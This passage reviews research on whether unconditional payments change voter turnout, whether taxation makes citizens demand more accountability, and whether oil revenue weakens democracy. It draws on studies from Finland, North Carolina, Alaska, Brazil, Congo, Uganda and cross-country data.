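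Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen (2024), in *Policy feedback and voter turnout*, compared the two groups' turnout in the municipal elections of April 2017, about three months after the first payment. Only some polling districts had digital records, so the comparison covered 655 recipients and almost 54,000 people in the control group. Turnout was 35.9 percent in the control group and, on average, 2.9 points higher among recipients. The difference is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, and the data are consistent with anything from no effect to a rise of about 6 points.

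The result is clearer for people who vote in some elections and skip others. Hirvonen and colleagues predicted how likely each person was to vote from characteristics such as age, education and occupation, and treated the middle half as marginal voters. Basic income raised turnout in this group by 6.5 percentage points from a base of 34.9 percent, or by 8.4 points when the researchers sorted people another way. It had no detectable effect on the quarters most and least likely to vote. The researchers had expected this from studies of get-out-the-vote campaigns, because a small push is most likely to change the behavior of someone who is already close to voting.

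In the same districts, 63 percent of employed people voted, compared with 36 percent of the unemployed. Hirvonen and colleagues note that the 6.5-point gain is about 24 percent of this 27-point gap. But that gain applies only to the middle half of the unemployed. The average gain of 2.9 points would raise turnout among all the unemployed from about 36 to 39 percent, closing roughly a tenth of the gap. Even if the true effect were 6 points, at the top of the plausible range, a gap of about 21 points would remain.

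This gap is a poor basis for predicting voter turnout if AI took people's jobs, because people who are unemployed in an ordinary year differ from those with jobs in ways that also affect voting. Only about a fifth of the Finnish sample had graduated from a university-preparatory high school. A bookkeeper who had voted for twenty years would still have that habit after losing her job.

Turnout rose by 5.4 points among recipients who were unemployed for more than nine months of 2017. Among those who had jobs for more than nine months, it fell by 2.3 points, a change well within the range of chance. If money had caused the overall rise, it should have appeared mainly among recipients who found work, because only they were better off than comparable people in the control group. Hirvonen and colleagues take the results as a sign that freedom from conditions mattered more than income. The evidence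 is only suggestive, because the difference between the two groups is not statistically significant.

The survey evidence fits the same explanation. Recipients trusted parliament, politicians and other people more than the control group did, and felt more able to influence social issues. These differences were modest, at about 0.16 to 0.23 standard deviations. Trust in parliament also rose among the people least likely to vote, but it started very low and may not have risen enough to make them vote. However, few people answered the survey. The interviews also took place in the last three months of 2018, more than a year after the municipal elections, so they can't show that recipients' trust had already risen when they voted.

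The experiment may also understate the effect of an unconditional payment, because many recipients claimed other benefits, such as a supplement for children, that still required them to look for work. In the first year, 65 percent of recipients drew up an employment plan with a caseworker, compared with 70 percent of the control group. But Finns attach little stigma to benefits and all the major parties supported the trial, so the response to the same payment might be more divided in the United States.

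Part of the effect lasted after the payments ended. In the April 2019 parliamentary elections, turnout among marginal voters was still 4.9 percentage points higher for those who had received the basic income. By the 2021 municipal elections, the difference was 3.3 points and no longer distinguishable from zero.

### Payments from a tribe, a state and a town

Temporary trials can't show what happens to people who grow up with unearned income. In the late 1990s, the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians opened a casino in North Carolina and began sharing part of the profits among all its adult members, whether or not they worked. The payments averaged about $4,700 a year in 2000 dollars. Researchers had been following local children since 1993 for a mental health study that included Cherokee families and neighbors who did not qualify for the money. Akee and colleagues later looked up these children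 and their parents in public voting records.

The payments had no effect on parents' turnout, whatever their prior income, and the estimate is precise. The children were between 13 and 17 when the payments began. Among those from the poorer half of households, the payments raised turnout in adulthood by 8 to 20 percentage points, depending on their age and on how Akee and colleagues measured voting. Turnout did not change among children from better-off households, so the gap between the two groups closed.

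Akee and colleagues found little sign that the children had copied their parents or that mothers' education and jobs explained the result. They found some evidence that the children were more likely to finish high school on time and developed better social skills. The tribe may have directly encouraged graduation, because it held back each child's own share until adulthood and released it earlier to those who graduated. The small sample also contributes to the wide range of estimates, since only about 350 of the 1,420 children in the original study were American Indian. Gratitude is an unlikely explanation, since the tribe provided the money and the votes were in American national elections.

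Alaska's oil dividend usually arrives in October, a month before general elections. Loeffler (2022), in *Does a universal basic income affect voter turnout?*, compared Alaska's turnout before and after the first payment in 1982 with turnout in the rest of the country over the same years. The simplest analysis gives a rise of 8.3 percentage points in the 1982 election. Adjusting for differences in population, the economy and registration rules increases the estimate to 18.2 points. The estimate is fragile because it changes so much with these adjustments. The data also include only two elections before the dividend, and in November 1982 Alaskans were voting on whether to pay for moving their state capital, which could have raised turnout by itself.

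In *Cash Transfers and Voter Turnout* (2022), James, Rivera and Smith used yearly changes in the size of the dividend to estimate its effect on turnout. They found that a 10 percent larger check, or about $180 more, raised turnout in elections for governor by 1.4 percentage points. The effect was strongest among young people, poor people and racial minorities. The money did not seem to make voting easier in practical terms, and James and colleagues think it worked by making people on low incomes less apathetic.

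Spending power alone is unlikely to explain an effect of that size. If turnout rose by 1.4 points for every $180, the $12,000 a year that OpenResearch's participants received would have raised it by more than 90 points. Responses to money are rarely proportional over such a range, but the participants in Texas and Illinois did not respond at all. If the Alaskan estimates are right, the dividend must affect voters in some way that the charities' payments did not. It arrives just before an election, and it comes from a state whose elected officials can change the amount.

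Loeffler also mentions a study by Paasha Mahdavi of an older Alaskan program, which paid elderly people who had lived in the state for at least 25 years. Those whose payments had started before the 1976 election were less likely to vote in it. Mahdavi attributes this to people with money in hand caring more about spending it than about the election result. This is what people fear from unearned income, but the sample was small and the other studies do not show the same pattern.

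Araújo (2023) estimates in *Mobilization versus Mitigation* that a citizens' basic income raised voter turnout in the Brazilian town of Maricá, near Rio de Janeiro, by 3 percentage points. The estimate uses results from polling stations across the state over more than two decades. Maricá funds the program from its oil and gas royalties. Araújo reports that 42,000 of the town's 165,000 inhabitants received 170 reais (about $35) a month, in a local currency that only shops in the town accept. Recipients must have lived there for three years and earn less than three times the minimum wage.

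Turnout stayed level in Maricá while it fell elsewhere in the state, which suggests that the money kept existing voters from dropping out rather than bringing new people into politics. Voting is compulsory in Brazil, but about 20 percent of registered voters abstain, and they are disproportionately poor. A townwide effect of 3 points is surprisingly large for a payment that reached about a quarter of residents. If nobody else changed their behavior, the payment would have had to raise recipients' turnout by about 12 points. Araújo gets a similar result when comparing Maricá only with other oil-producing towns, but other changes particular to Maricá in those years could still account for some of the effect.

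### Why the results differ

| Payment | Who paid | How long it lasted | Effect on turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 a month in Texas and Illinois (*The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*) | Charities | Three years | None detected |
| Lottery prizes in Sweden (Brännlund and colleagues) | Lotteries and banks | Permanent, though winners spend it down | Close to zero for winners and their children |
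| Lottery prizes in Norway (Geys and Sørensen) | State-owned gambling companies | Permanent, if saved | Up 1.6 to 1.9 points just after a win |
| €560 a month in Finland (Hirvonen and colleagues) | National government | Two years | Up 2.9 points on average |
| Casino payments in North Carolina (Akee and colleagues) | Tribe | No end date | None for parents; up 8 to 20 points for children from poorer homes |
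| Alaska's dividend (James and colleagues) | State government | No end date | Up 1.4 points in elections for governor per extra $180 |
| Basic income in Maricá (Araújo) | Town government | No end date | Up 3 points |

The effect on adult turnout seems to depend on who provides the money. Turnout rose most clearly when the money came from the government whose elections the researchers were studying, or from another level of government in the same country. It rose little or not at all after payments from charities, lotteries and the tribe. OpenResearch similarly concludes from its own trial that the results of earlier studies of government transfers reflected people's views about who deserved credit for the money rather than the effect of having more of it.

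But the quality of the evidence varies along the same lines. The studies in Alaska and Maricá each rely on a single place, where something else might have changed, and they report some of the largest effects on adults. Studies of individuals selected by chance mostly report small effects or none. Finland is an exception, but its average effect is only borderline significant. None of these studies gave some people money from a government and others the same amount from a charity, which would directly test whether the source matters. In Mexico, Ana De La O found that an early cash transfer program had raised turnout, but Kosuke Imai, Gary King and Carlos Velasco Rivera reanalyzed the evidence and found no significant effect.

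The conditions attached to benefits are the best candidate for a cause other than the amount of money. In Finland the recipients and the control group had roughly the same income, and the main difference was whether an official could penalize them. Hirvonen and colleagues also cite Sara Watson's research on Britain, which links stricter conditions on benefits to lower political participation. People may have less reason to see government as an opponent if nobody can suspend their payments for a missed appointment. That would support Soss against Mead, though neither was writing about payments that go to everyone.

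Whether payments are permanent does not explain much about turnout by itself. Cherokee parents could expect payments for the rest of their lives and did not vote more, while Finns who received payments for only two years may have. Many adults already have settled voting habits, and in most of these studies adult turnout changed by a few percentage points at most.

The age at which people first receive money could matter more, but two careful studies disagree. Swedish children whose parents won the lottery were no more likely to vote as adults, and the data exclude a rise of more than 0.6 points in national elections for each $100,000 won. Poor children in Sweden already had good schools, health care and family benefits, so a prize may have added less to their prospects than casino payments did for Cherokee children in rural North Carolina. The Cherokee payments also went to a whole community,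 so a child's friends and cousins received them too. Either difference could explain why the results differ. A universal payment in a rich country would reach whole communities, as the Cherokee payments did, but its poor children would already have substantial public support, as in Sweden.

Current evidence suggests that money alone has very little effect on whether adults vote, and that freeing recipients from official supervision may raise turnout by a few percentage points. The effect on children's later voting may be larger, but the evidence for this comes from one community. These findings give little support to the fear that people who live partly on unearned income stop voting, or to the republican hope that financial independence turns people into active citizens, at least for voting.

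### What turnout leaves out

Voting takes an hour or so every few years, but holding a government to account between elections takes organization. Jobs have helped people organize in ways that a payment doesn't replace. In the resource model, people learn political skills partly at work, by writing letters, running meetings and persuading colleagues. Unions also recruit there. Most recipients in the trials stayed in the labor market and had workmates and employed neighbors, so the trials provide little evidence about how well people would organize if few of them had ever worked.

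American pensioners show that people who live on a government payment can organize well. Richer people usually participate more in politics, but the political scientist Andrea Campbell found in 2002 that poorer pensioners were more likely than richer ones to write to officials about Social Security, the federal pension, and to vote or give money because of it. The pension made up more of their income, so they had a stronger reason to defend it. But pensioners also had allies, because working taxpayers expected the same pension one day.

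Voters can react more strongly to losing benefits than to gaining them. Baumgartner, in *The Electoral Effects of Conditional Cash Transfers*, describes a similar pattern in Brazil, where families receive money on condition that, for example, their children attend school. Expanding the benefits increased turnout but brought governing parties little lasting support, while voters appear to have punished those parties when families lost benefits. Araújo interprets earlier research on the same kind of program as showing that it won votes for the governing party without raising turnout, so the effect on turnout remains in dispute. If voters do punish cuts, governments that can lose elections have a reason to keep paying benefits.

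Turnout also does not measure how much voters know. *Employment, Wages, and Voter Turnout* finds that when jobs and wages improve in an American county, fewer people vote in elections for governor, Congress and the state legislature, though turnout for president does not change. More voters also leave some contests on their ballots blank. Data on individuals suggest that this is because people who work more follow the news less and know less about politics. On this evidence, people with more free time might be better informed about the offices that get little attention.

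The villagers of Marienthal had plenty of free time but canceled their newspapers, though people with an adequate income might keep theirs. Extra time did not make the OpenResearch participants more politically active either, even though most of them were neither destitute nor jobless. More time seems to make it easier to follow public affairs without giving people a reason to do so.

The largest omission from turnout data is whether voters are free to choose. In many poor districts, politicians hand out food, medicine or cash and expect votes in return, which political scientists call clientelism. A person who depends on this help may vote in every election and still have no independent say. Families that one bad harvest or illness could ruin are the easiest to recruit because they need someone to turn to. If more secure incomes free people from these patrons, they could gain political independence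 without any change in turnout.

In the dry northeast of Brazil, families who run out of water often ask local politicians for help. For *Vulnerability and Clientelism* (2022), Gustavo Bobonis, Paul Gertler, Marco Gonzalez-Navarro and Simeon Nichter arranged for randomly chosen households to receive a cistern that stores rainwater for the dry months. These households then asked politicians for fewer private favors. The drop was largest among people who had probably been in a clientelist relationship, and it persisted a year after the election campaign. Support for sitting mayors, who usually have the most favors to hand out, also fell.

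A Ugandan experiment came closer to providing an income. The government invited groups of young people to propose small businesses and chose 265 of 535 eligible groups at random for grants of nearly $400 per member. Four years later, recipients earned 38 percent more than the others. In *Do Anti-Poverty Programs Sway Voters?* (2018), Christopher Blattman, Mathilde Emeriau and Nathan Fiala report that recipients were more likely to join, campaign for and vote for opposition parties, and that the grants did not make them more loyal to the government. The researchers suspect that many had already favored the opposition and could now say so in public because they no longer relied on the government for favors.

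These trials are the best evidence here for the republican claim that material security makes people politically independent, and they are more relevant to it than any turnout figure. But the participants were very poor, and neither trial provided a regular income. The benefits they did provide would also be hard to take back. A Brazilian mayor could not empty a family's cistern as punishment for a disloyal vote, and the Ugandan government could not reclaim money that people had already spent on tools and training. A government that pays people's living costs every month can threaten to stop, and a voter with no wages to fall back on would have to take that threat seriously.

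## Whether untaxed citizens hold government to account less

People who live on a public payment may also stop paying taxes. Many political scientists think this would weaken citizens' hold over government even if the payment were secure, because people watch public money less closely when it doesn't come from their own taxes. If officials wasted a tenth of the revenue from data centers, a former bookkeeper living on the payment might not notice, or might not much mind.

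The usual argument about rentier states has two parts. One is that untaxed citizens hold government to account less. The other is that governments with their own revenue can refuse their citizens' demands, and the evidence for this comes mainly from comparisons between countries. The claim about citizens is easier to test on its own, because researchers can tax some people and not others, or tell people different things about where a budget came from. They then measure the demand for accountability, meaning how willing people are to monitor officials and to give something up to punish bad ones.

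### Why a tax might make people more demanding

The oldest explanation is bargaining. A ruler who needs revenue and can't easily seize it has to offer something in return, because people can withhold their money until he does. Their bargaining power comes from economic necessity, since they have it only if the ruler needs their money.

Other explanations would hold even if the government did not need its citizens. People tend to mind losing $100 more than they enjoy gaining $100, which psychologists call loss aversion, so stolen taxes may anger them more than stolen oil money. People who pay in may feel that the budget belongs to them. A tax bill also gives them information about how much money the government has and which officials are responsible for it. Where the state has been nearly absent, people may take the arrival of a tax collector as a sign that it is now capable enough to be worth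 petitioning. People could act on any of these by voting. *Income Taxes and Political Accountability* presents a model in which income taxes affect politicians through elections, with no negotiation over payment.

Martin (2016), in *Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability*, worked out the loss-aversion explanation formally. A citizen judges their situation by

x = y(1 − t) + G − r

where y is income before tax, t is the tax rate, G is the value of the public services they receive and r is the reference point, the level they regard as normal. Martin assumes that people take their income before tax as normal, so r = y. For an untaxed citizen x is then simply G, and any public service feels like a gain. A taxed citizen starts below zero by the amount of the tax and needs public services just to get back to normal.

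Suppose two governments each have $1,000 per citizen, and officials in both steal $300 and spend $700 on services. The first government gets its money from oil, so each citizen gains $700 and misses out on another $300. The second gets its money from taxes, so each citizen pays $1,000, receives $700 in services, and loses $300. If people weigh a loss twice as heavily as a missed gain, the theft counts as 300 for an untaxed citizen and 600 for a taxed one.

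In the model, a citizen punishes the government when β × Δu > c. Here Δu is the satisfaction they lost to the theft, β is how much they care about punishing it, and c is what they give up by acting, such as a day spent at a protest. With β at 1 and c at 400, only the taxed citizen protests. The untaxed citizen would put up with theft of up to $400, and the taxed citizen up to $200. A tax should make the most difference to citizens who care a moderate amount about punishing theft, because those who care very little never protest and those who care a great deal protest even without a tax.

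The result depends on what income the model assumes people regard as normal. If employees think of their take-home pay as their income, they would not feel the tax as a loss, and the model would predict little difference between them and untaxed citizens.

### Tax collectors in Kananga

The most realistic experiment took place in Kananga, a city of about a million in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2015 the provincial government lost a diamond-rich territory, and about 40 percent of its revenue, when the country redrew its provinces. The governor turned to a property tax that almost no resident had ever paid. In 2016 collectors went door to door in randomly chosen neighborhoods, wrote a taxpayer number on each house and asked most owners for about $2, roughly a typical household's daily income. Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, compared 356 neighborhoods with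 and without these visits. The campaign raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1 to 11.6 percent.

The government later invited residents of both kinds of neighborhood to town hall meetings. It also accepted anonymous evaluations of its work, which people had to take to a locked box downtown. In the untaxed neighborhoods, 16 percent of those invited attended a meeting or submitted an evaluation, and the tax campaign raised that share by 5 percentage points, or 31 percent. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in fares and lost time. On average, eight months had passed since the collectors' visit, and the effect showed no sign of fading.

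In taxed neighborhoods, 86 percent of the people who took part had not paid. Households that collectors had registered were about 4 percentage points more likely to participate than those they had missed, but people who had paid were no more active than registered neighbors who hadn't. Weigel thinks bargaining best explains this pattern, since people who have not yet paid still have something to withhold. About a third of the comments at the meetings explicitly asked for better government in exchange for taxes. One speaker asked why his district should pay "when the roads are in such disastrous condition."

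Bargaining doesn't fully explain the participation, because people who had already paid, and so could no longer withhold payment, also took part. Residents of taxed neighborhoods also came to believe that the government collected more money and that officials stole less of it, and participation rose more where people had previously had little contact with the state. Both results suggest that the campaign worked partly as a signal. But households that collectors visited several times, and that so received a stronger signal, were no more active than those visited once.

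So few people in Kananga paid the tax that the study can't exclude an effect of paying as large as the effect of being registered, even though it found none. The study therefore provides good evidence that asking people for tax makes them more demanding, but much less evidence about whether paying it does.

### Taking the money away in a laboratory

Martin designed a game in Kampala, Uganda, that left no room for bargaining. Each of 296 people played a citizen paired with a "leader". In one version, the citizen received 1,000 shillings (about $0.40) and lost half of it to a tax, which the experimenters doubled and gave to the leader. In the other, the citizen received 500 shillings and the leader got 1,000 as a grant. Either way, the citizen then had 500 shillings and the leader had 1,000, and the leader chose how much to give the citizen. A dissatisfied citizen could pay 100 shillings to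 have 400 taken from the leader, which benefited no one.

On average, untaxed citizens punished leaders who handed over less than 408 shillings. Taxed citizens demanded 460, about 13 percent more, and the increase was 30 percent among those with the most experience of paying taxes outside the laboratory. As the model predicts, the tax mattered most to people who were neither very lenient nor very strict. When Martin let uninvolved third parties decide on the punishment, the tax made no difference. This suggests that taxed citizens demanded more because they were angry at losing their own money, rather than because people in general hold leaders to a stricter standard over tax money.

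Sjursen (2023), in *Accountability and taxation*, tested whether citizens hold leaders to account more when taxes come from money they worked for. Her participants were American workers on an online job platform. A leader decided how much of a $2 fund to invest in a pool, which grew by half and was then split equally between leader and citizen. Citizens could punish a leader who kept too much by paying 5 cents to take 50 cents from the leader. Sjursen varied whether the fund came from the players' work or from a windfall, and whether it went straight to the leader or passed through the players' hands first. The table shows the largest share of the fund, on average, that a leader could invest and still be punished, so higher numbers mean more demanding citizens.

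| Origin of the fund | Went straight to the leader | Players received it, then paid it as tax |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Players' own work | 0.31 | 0.37 |

Only the group that had both earned the money and held it before paying differed detectably from the group in the top left corner of the table, by 0.19 standard deviations, and even that result narrowly misses the usual 5 percent significance threshold. The results are too weak to support Sjursen's conclusion that both features are necessary. The taxed windfall group was closer to the group that had worked for its money than to the untaxed one, and the gap between the two taxed groups is well within the range of chance. Work made almost no difference when the money went straight to the leader. If anything, having the money taken away seems to matter more than having earned it.

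Sjursen also found that the earned tax did not make participants who did not work full-time more demanding, and that they differed significantly from full-time workers. This result needs testing again because she accidentally left employment out of the comparisons she published in advance. Still, it resembles Martin's finding that the tax had the strongest effect on people who were used to paying taxes. People who have never had a job might therefore react differently to a tax than people who have worked for years.

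### Whether information or ownership could replace a tax

If taxes lead people to hold government to account by changing what they feel or know, a government that doesn't tax, or a campaign group, might produce the same effect another way. Paler (2013), in *Keeping the Public Purse*, tested this with 1,863 people during a public awareness campaign in Indonesia. Some did an exercise that simulated paying tax into the local budget, while others learned about a budget that came from a windfall. Separately, some received information about how the government spent its money. The tax exercise made people more willing to monitor the budget and to act against the incumbent. But among people who received the spending information, the windfall group cared as much about misuse as the tax group.

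This is the most hopeful result for a society without taxpayers, because publishing accounts is easier than reviving an income tax. However, it comes from one study, and the tax exercise did not significantly change how much people took part in politics. FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in an online record of replications, describes an attempt to reproduce eight of Paler's claims from her data and code. Three claims reproduced exactly, four reproduced approximately, and one did not reproduce. The entry counts the study as "failed", which seems harsh when seven of the eight claims reproduced at least approximately. The attempt checked only her calculations and did not repeat the experiment with new people.

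*Owning It* (Brandon de la Cuesta, Lucy Martin, Helen Milner and Daniel Nielson, 2022) argues that citizens' sense of owning public money, whether from oil, aid or taxes, affects how they hold leaders to account. *Public Resources and Accountability* (Alvarado, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. In laboratory games, people became more willing to punish leaders when researchers encouraged them to think of the budget as their own. In a national survey in Uganda, similar encouragement raised the sense of ownership but changed behavior only among people who felt they had little influence over politics. An earlier study of Ghana and Uganda, by de la Cuesta, Milner, Nielson and Steve Knack, had questioned whether people there feel more ownership of taxes than of oil revenue.

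Alvarado and colleagues tested this idea in Peruvian villages whose local governments receive a share of mining fees. They told some people that the municipal budget came from local taxes and others that it came from mining, while holding its size constant, and encouraged some in each group to see the money as theirs. The encouragement slightly increased people's sense of ownership over tax money but not over mining money. It had no effect on people who reported paying fewer than two kinds of tax. Those who felt more ownership said they intended to monitor their local government more closely, but they were no more likely to take any action that required a sacrifice.

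It therefore seems hard to persuade people that mining revenue belongs to them simply by telling them so. A monthly dividend might be more convincing than a researcher's message, but none of these experiments tested one. The Peruvian data also suggest that information and a sense of ownership work better together, so a government that published its accounts to people who felt no claim on the money might get less scrutiny than Paler's result implies.

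When taxpayers demand more, some of their demands may be for private benefits rather than better government. Among the Peruvians who sent a message to their mayor, those who had heard about taxes were more likely than those who had heard about mining to ask for benefits for themselves or a narrow group. If taxpayers expect something back, some will want a private favor, and that kind of exchange sustains clientelism.

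### How large and how general the effect is

The effects in laboratory studies are small. Sjursen converted the results of several studies to a common measure, the share of the fund that citizens demand. Taxing unearned money raised that share by about 5 percentage points in Martin's game, 4 in Sjursen's own, and only 2 when de la Cuesta and his colleagues repeated the game in Uganda. Taxing earned money raised it by 7 points. These taxes made people slightly less tolerant of selfishness, but a tax would make few highly tolerant people vigilant.

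Tax collection raised participation in Kananga from 16 to 21 percent, and the increase is more impressive because people gave up a day's income to take part. But nearly everyone there was dealing with the tax authority for the first time, and the novelty may explain much of the response. Weigel did not measure whether the government became more responsive. Participation rose only at the level of government that collected the tax. People reported no more interest in national politics and slightly less contact with their local chiefs.

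Surveys give little sign that people who pay tax generally hold government to account more. The Transparency and Accountability Initiative's *Taxation and Accountability in Developing Countries* (2018) reviewed four multi-country studies of whether taxation is linked to citizens' attitudes or behavior, and three found no link. The two single-country studies that found a link were Paler's and Martin's. Surveys are a weak test, because people who pay tax differ from those who don't in income, education and much else. Even so, if taxes made a large difference everywhere, it should be easier to see.

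All the experiments add a tax, or the idea of one, and test whether people demand more of government. The worry about unearned income is that people who have paid taxes for years, in countries with courts, newspapers and opposition parties, will demand less once they stop paying. They might keep their old expectations for a long time but fail to pass them on to their children, and no experiment has run long enough to find out.

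Uganda comes closest to such a case. Until 2006 every adult man owed a graduated tax and could be jailed for not paying it, so there was little bargaining over it. The government abolished the tax after the opposition campaigned against it, and Martin reports that local observers commonly believe people then became less engaged with government. In 2012 investigators found that almost $20 million in foreign aid had vanished from the prime minister's office, and the press reported no protests about it. But when the town of Lira stopped collecting garbage that year from a market where vendors paid fees to trade, the vendors dumped buckets of garbage in front of city hall, and collection quickly resumed.

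The vendors were losing customers to the smell of the garbage, so they would have had reason to protest even if they had paid nothing to use the market. The missing aid did no such visible harm. People may respond to visible harm at least as much as to the source of the money.

### Taxes on unearned income and on spending

People without wages could still pay tax on dividends, public payments or purchases. Sjursen advises governments that want vigilant citizens to tax earned income rather than windfalls, and to collect the tax after people have been paid instead of having employers withhold it. The evidence supports the advice about withholding better than the advice about earned income, because people in the Ugandan games became more demanding after losing money that researchers had given them. A tax on unearned income might therefore preserve some of taxation's psychological effect, as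 long as people received the full amount before paying the tax.

Paying citizens and then taxing back part of the money would not preserve their bargaining power, even if they felt the loss vividly. A landlord in Kananga who refuses to pay tax keeps $2 that the governor wants, but if someone refuses to pay tax on a public payment, the government can deduct the tax from the next one.

Taxes on spending are easy to overlook. De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?*, ran 72 sessions of the punishment game in Kampala in which players first bought soap, rice or another small item. Showing players that part of the price was a tax paid to the leader made them more demanding, much as a direct tax did. The effect was half as large when the experimenters included the tax in the price and mentioned it only during training. Afterwards, 69 percent of players who had seen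 the tax could say where the leader's money came from, compared with 30 percent of those for whom it was hidden.

Real consumption taxes probably work like hidden ones, since shoppers get used to higher prices and many countries show only the total price on the shelf. Across 194 countries from 1980 to 2018, de la Cuesta and colleagues found that greater reliance on indirect taxes was associated with weaker accountability to citizens, while greater reliance on direct taxes was not. This correlation doesn't establish which came first. Weigel suggests that some governments choose taxes people don't notice because a visible tax politically mobilizes everyone it reaches, including the many who never pay.

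De la Cuesta and colleagues cite estimates that 44 percent of Americans and 43 percent of Britons already pay no income tax. But these people live among income taxpayers, who have their own reasons to monitor the budget and whose complaints may protect everyone else. If nearly everyone paid only a tax hidden in prices, few such taxpayers would be left to do this. Printing the tax separately on every receipt would cost little, and the Kampala results suggest it would help.

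Martin's model also implies that people can feel a loss without paying any tax. Someone who has received $2,000 a month for years will probably regard it as normal, so a cut to $1,800 would hurt as much as a new tax of $200. That person would have good reason to defend the payment but, as long as it kept arriving in full, much less reason to ask what the government does with the rest of its money.

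## Whether governments funded by oil and minerals give citizens less power

Even very demanding citizens may get nowhere if their government can refuse them without consequence. Experiments can't test this half of the rentier argument, because nobody can randomly assign oil fields to countries. Researchers instead compare countries with and without oil, follow countries whose oil is running down, and study towns that receive windfalls. Most of the country studies measure how democratic a country is, which is only a rough guide to citizens' political leverage, because a government can hold fair elections and still respond mainly to whoever funds it.

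### How rents could free a government from its citizens

The economist Hossein Mahdavy introduced the modern idea of the rentier state in 1970, in a study mainly of Iran. He described governments that regularly receive large rents from abroad and can therefore spend heavily without taxing people at home. Few scholars developed the idea until 1987, when Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani edited a book about it. Beblawi emphasized that producing oil rent takes very few people, so most of the population only receives and spends it. Luciani added that a government funded by taxing its own economy has to care whether that economy grows and what taxpayers think, whereas a government that distributes oil money does not.

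For three decades the evidence came mostly from case studies of the Middle East. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross tested the idea on data from around the world in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* He found that countries were less democratic when oil exports made up more of their economies. He and later writers describe three main mechanisms:

1. The government keeps taxes low, so people have less reason to demand a say in how it spends, and it has no need to bargain with them for revenue.
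2. It buys consent with subsidies, public jobs and favors for people who might otherwise oppose it.
3. It pays for police and soldiers who can suppress the opposition that remains.

Wiens, Poast and Clark point out in *The Political Resource Curse* that these mechanisms explain how an unaccountable ruler stays unaccountable, not how an accountable government would escape control. Where voters and a legislature already oversee the budget, leaders have less freedom to spend oil money on cronies or riot police. If so, rents should keep dictatorships in place but not necessarily end democracies.

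Resource rents may also make power more valuable, so that leaders fight harder to keep it. Ross (2015) reviews several models of this kind in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* and reports that the evidence for the separate mechanisms is weaker than the evidence for the overall pattern. The cross-country correlations that support the tax and spending explanations are somewhat fragile. But survey data from 15 African countries fit the tax explanation. Where resource rents rose, people noticed less tax enforcement and became less supportive of democratic government.

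### Comparing countries with their own past

Saudi Arabia has more oil than Denmark and is less democratic, but the two countries also differ in religion, history, neighbors and much else. Haber and Menaldo (2009), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that earlier studies could not separate the effect of oil from such differences. They used country fixed effects to test whether a country is less democratic than usual for that country when its oil income is higher than usual. Differences between countries that never change therefore cannot explain the result.

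The final version of Haber and Menaldo's paper, published in 2011, used data from 1800 to 2006 and found no sign that growing reliance on resources made countries less democratic. Haber and Menaldo also examined 53 resource-reliant countries one at a time. Only 8 tended to be less democratic when their resource income was higher, while 19 tended to be more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern.

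Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They first objected that the country-by-country analysis had no control group. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but states without oil became much more democratic over the same years, so oil may still have slowed democratization.

Andersen and Ross also objected that countries produced hardly any oil for most of the two centuries the data cover. Before 1918, no country produced $100 worth per person in a year. Only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Until the late 1960s, a handful of international companies, rather than governments, collected most of the rents from oil outside the West. During the 1970s, governments nationalized those companies' assets or forced better contracts on them. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments received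 only half of the profits from oil in the early 1960s, but 98 percent by 1974.

From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democracies more than twice as often as those with it. Andersen and Ross then reran Haber and Menaldo's statistical model, keeping its fixed effects but letting the effect of oil differ before and after 1980. In the later period, more oil was associated with less democracy.

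The size of the effect is less certain. In one version of the model, a country with an extra $2,618 of oil income per person loses 1 point on a 100-point democracy scale over five years. If the later period starts in 1984 instead of 1980, the loss is 4.7 points. Andersen and Ross think even 4.7 points is an underestimate, because the model averages autocracies, where they expect oil to matter, with democracies, where they expect no average effect.

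Andersen and Ross believe nationalization caused the change but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Oil prices also jumped in 1973 and 1979. And if the curse consists of dictatorships failing to democratize, it would be hard to see until many other dictatorships began to democratize, as they did in the 1980s and 1990s. Wiens and colleagues, who measured resource income as a share of the economy instead of in dollars per person, got similar results before and after 1979, so even the date of the change is in some doubt. If Andersen and Ross are right, though, oil has little effect on a country's politics until its government collects the money.

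### Missing statistics and missing countries

Most studies support Andersen and Ross's position. Ross reports that Anar Ahmadov's meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy, large enough to matter. But critics have proposed at least two flaws that most of these studies would share, and pooling the results can't remove a shared flaw.

Dictatorships publish fewer statistics than democracies do. Lall (2017), in *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate*, notes that researchers usually drop any country and year with a missing number, which leaves too many democracies in the data. He instead used multiple imputation, which fills each gap with several plausible values predicted from the rest of the data, runs the analysis on each completed version and averages the results. The margin of error grows when the filled-in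 values differ.

Ross's 2001 finding did not hold up well. His analysis left out 42 of 157 countries and underrepresented autocracies with little or no oil, which count against the theory. When Lall restored the missing cases, the estimated effect of oil shrank to about a fifth of its original size, and it was no longer distinguishable from zero after he adjusted for region.

Haber and Menaldo's data lacked 33 oil-producing autocracies, including every major producer that has never become democratic. When Lall restored these countries, the anti-democratic effect that Andersen and Ross had found for the years after 1980 grew by more than a third. Lall also reran several other well-known studies and concluded that there is a political resource curse, but only since the nationalizations of the 1970s.

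His method can add back countries whose statistics are missing, but not territories that never became countries. Benjamin Smith and David Waldner raise this problem in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* (2021), summarized in a University of Virginia announcement. They argue that oil influenced which territories on the Arabian Peninsula became independent states.

Suppose ten small monarchies are equally autocratic and five have oil. Those five attract a foreign protector and become countries, while larger neighbors absorb the rest. A researcher who later compares countries will find five lasting autocracies with oil and none without, and may conclude that oil preserved autocracy, even though the other five monarchies were just as autocratic before they were absorbed. *Colonial origins of the resource curse* applies a similar idea to Brunei, tracing its oil and politics back to colonial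 times. According to a summary by the publisher PoliSciData, the usual finding that oil helps autocracies survive disappears once Smith and Waldner correct for this bias.

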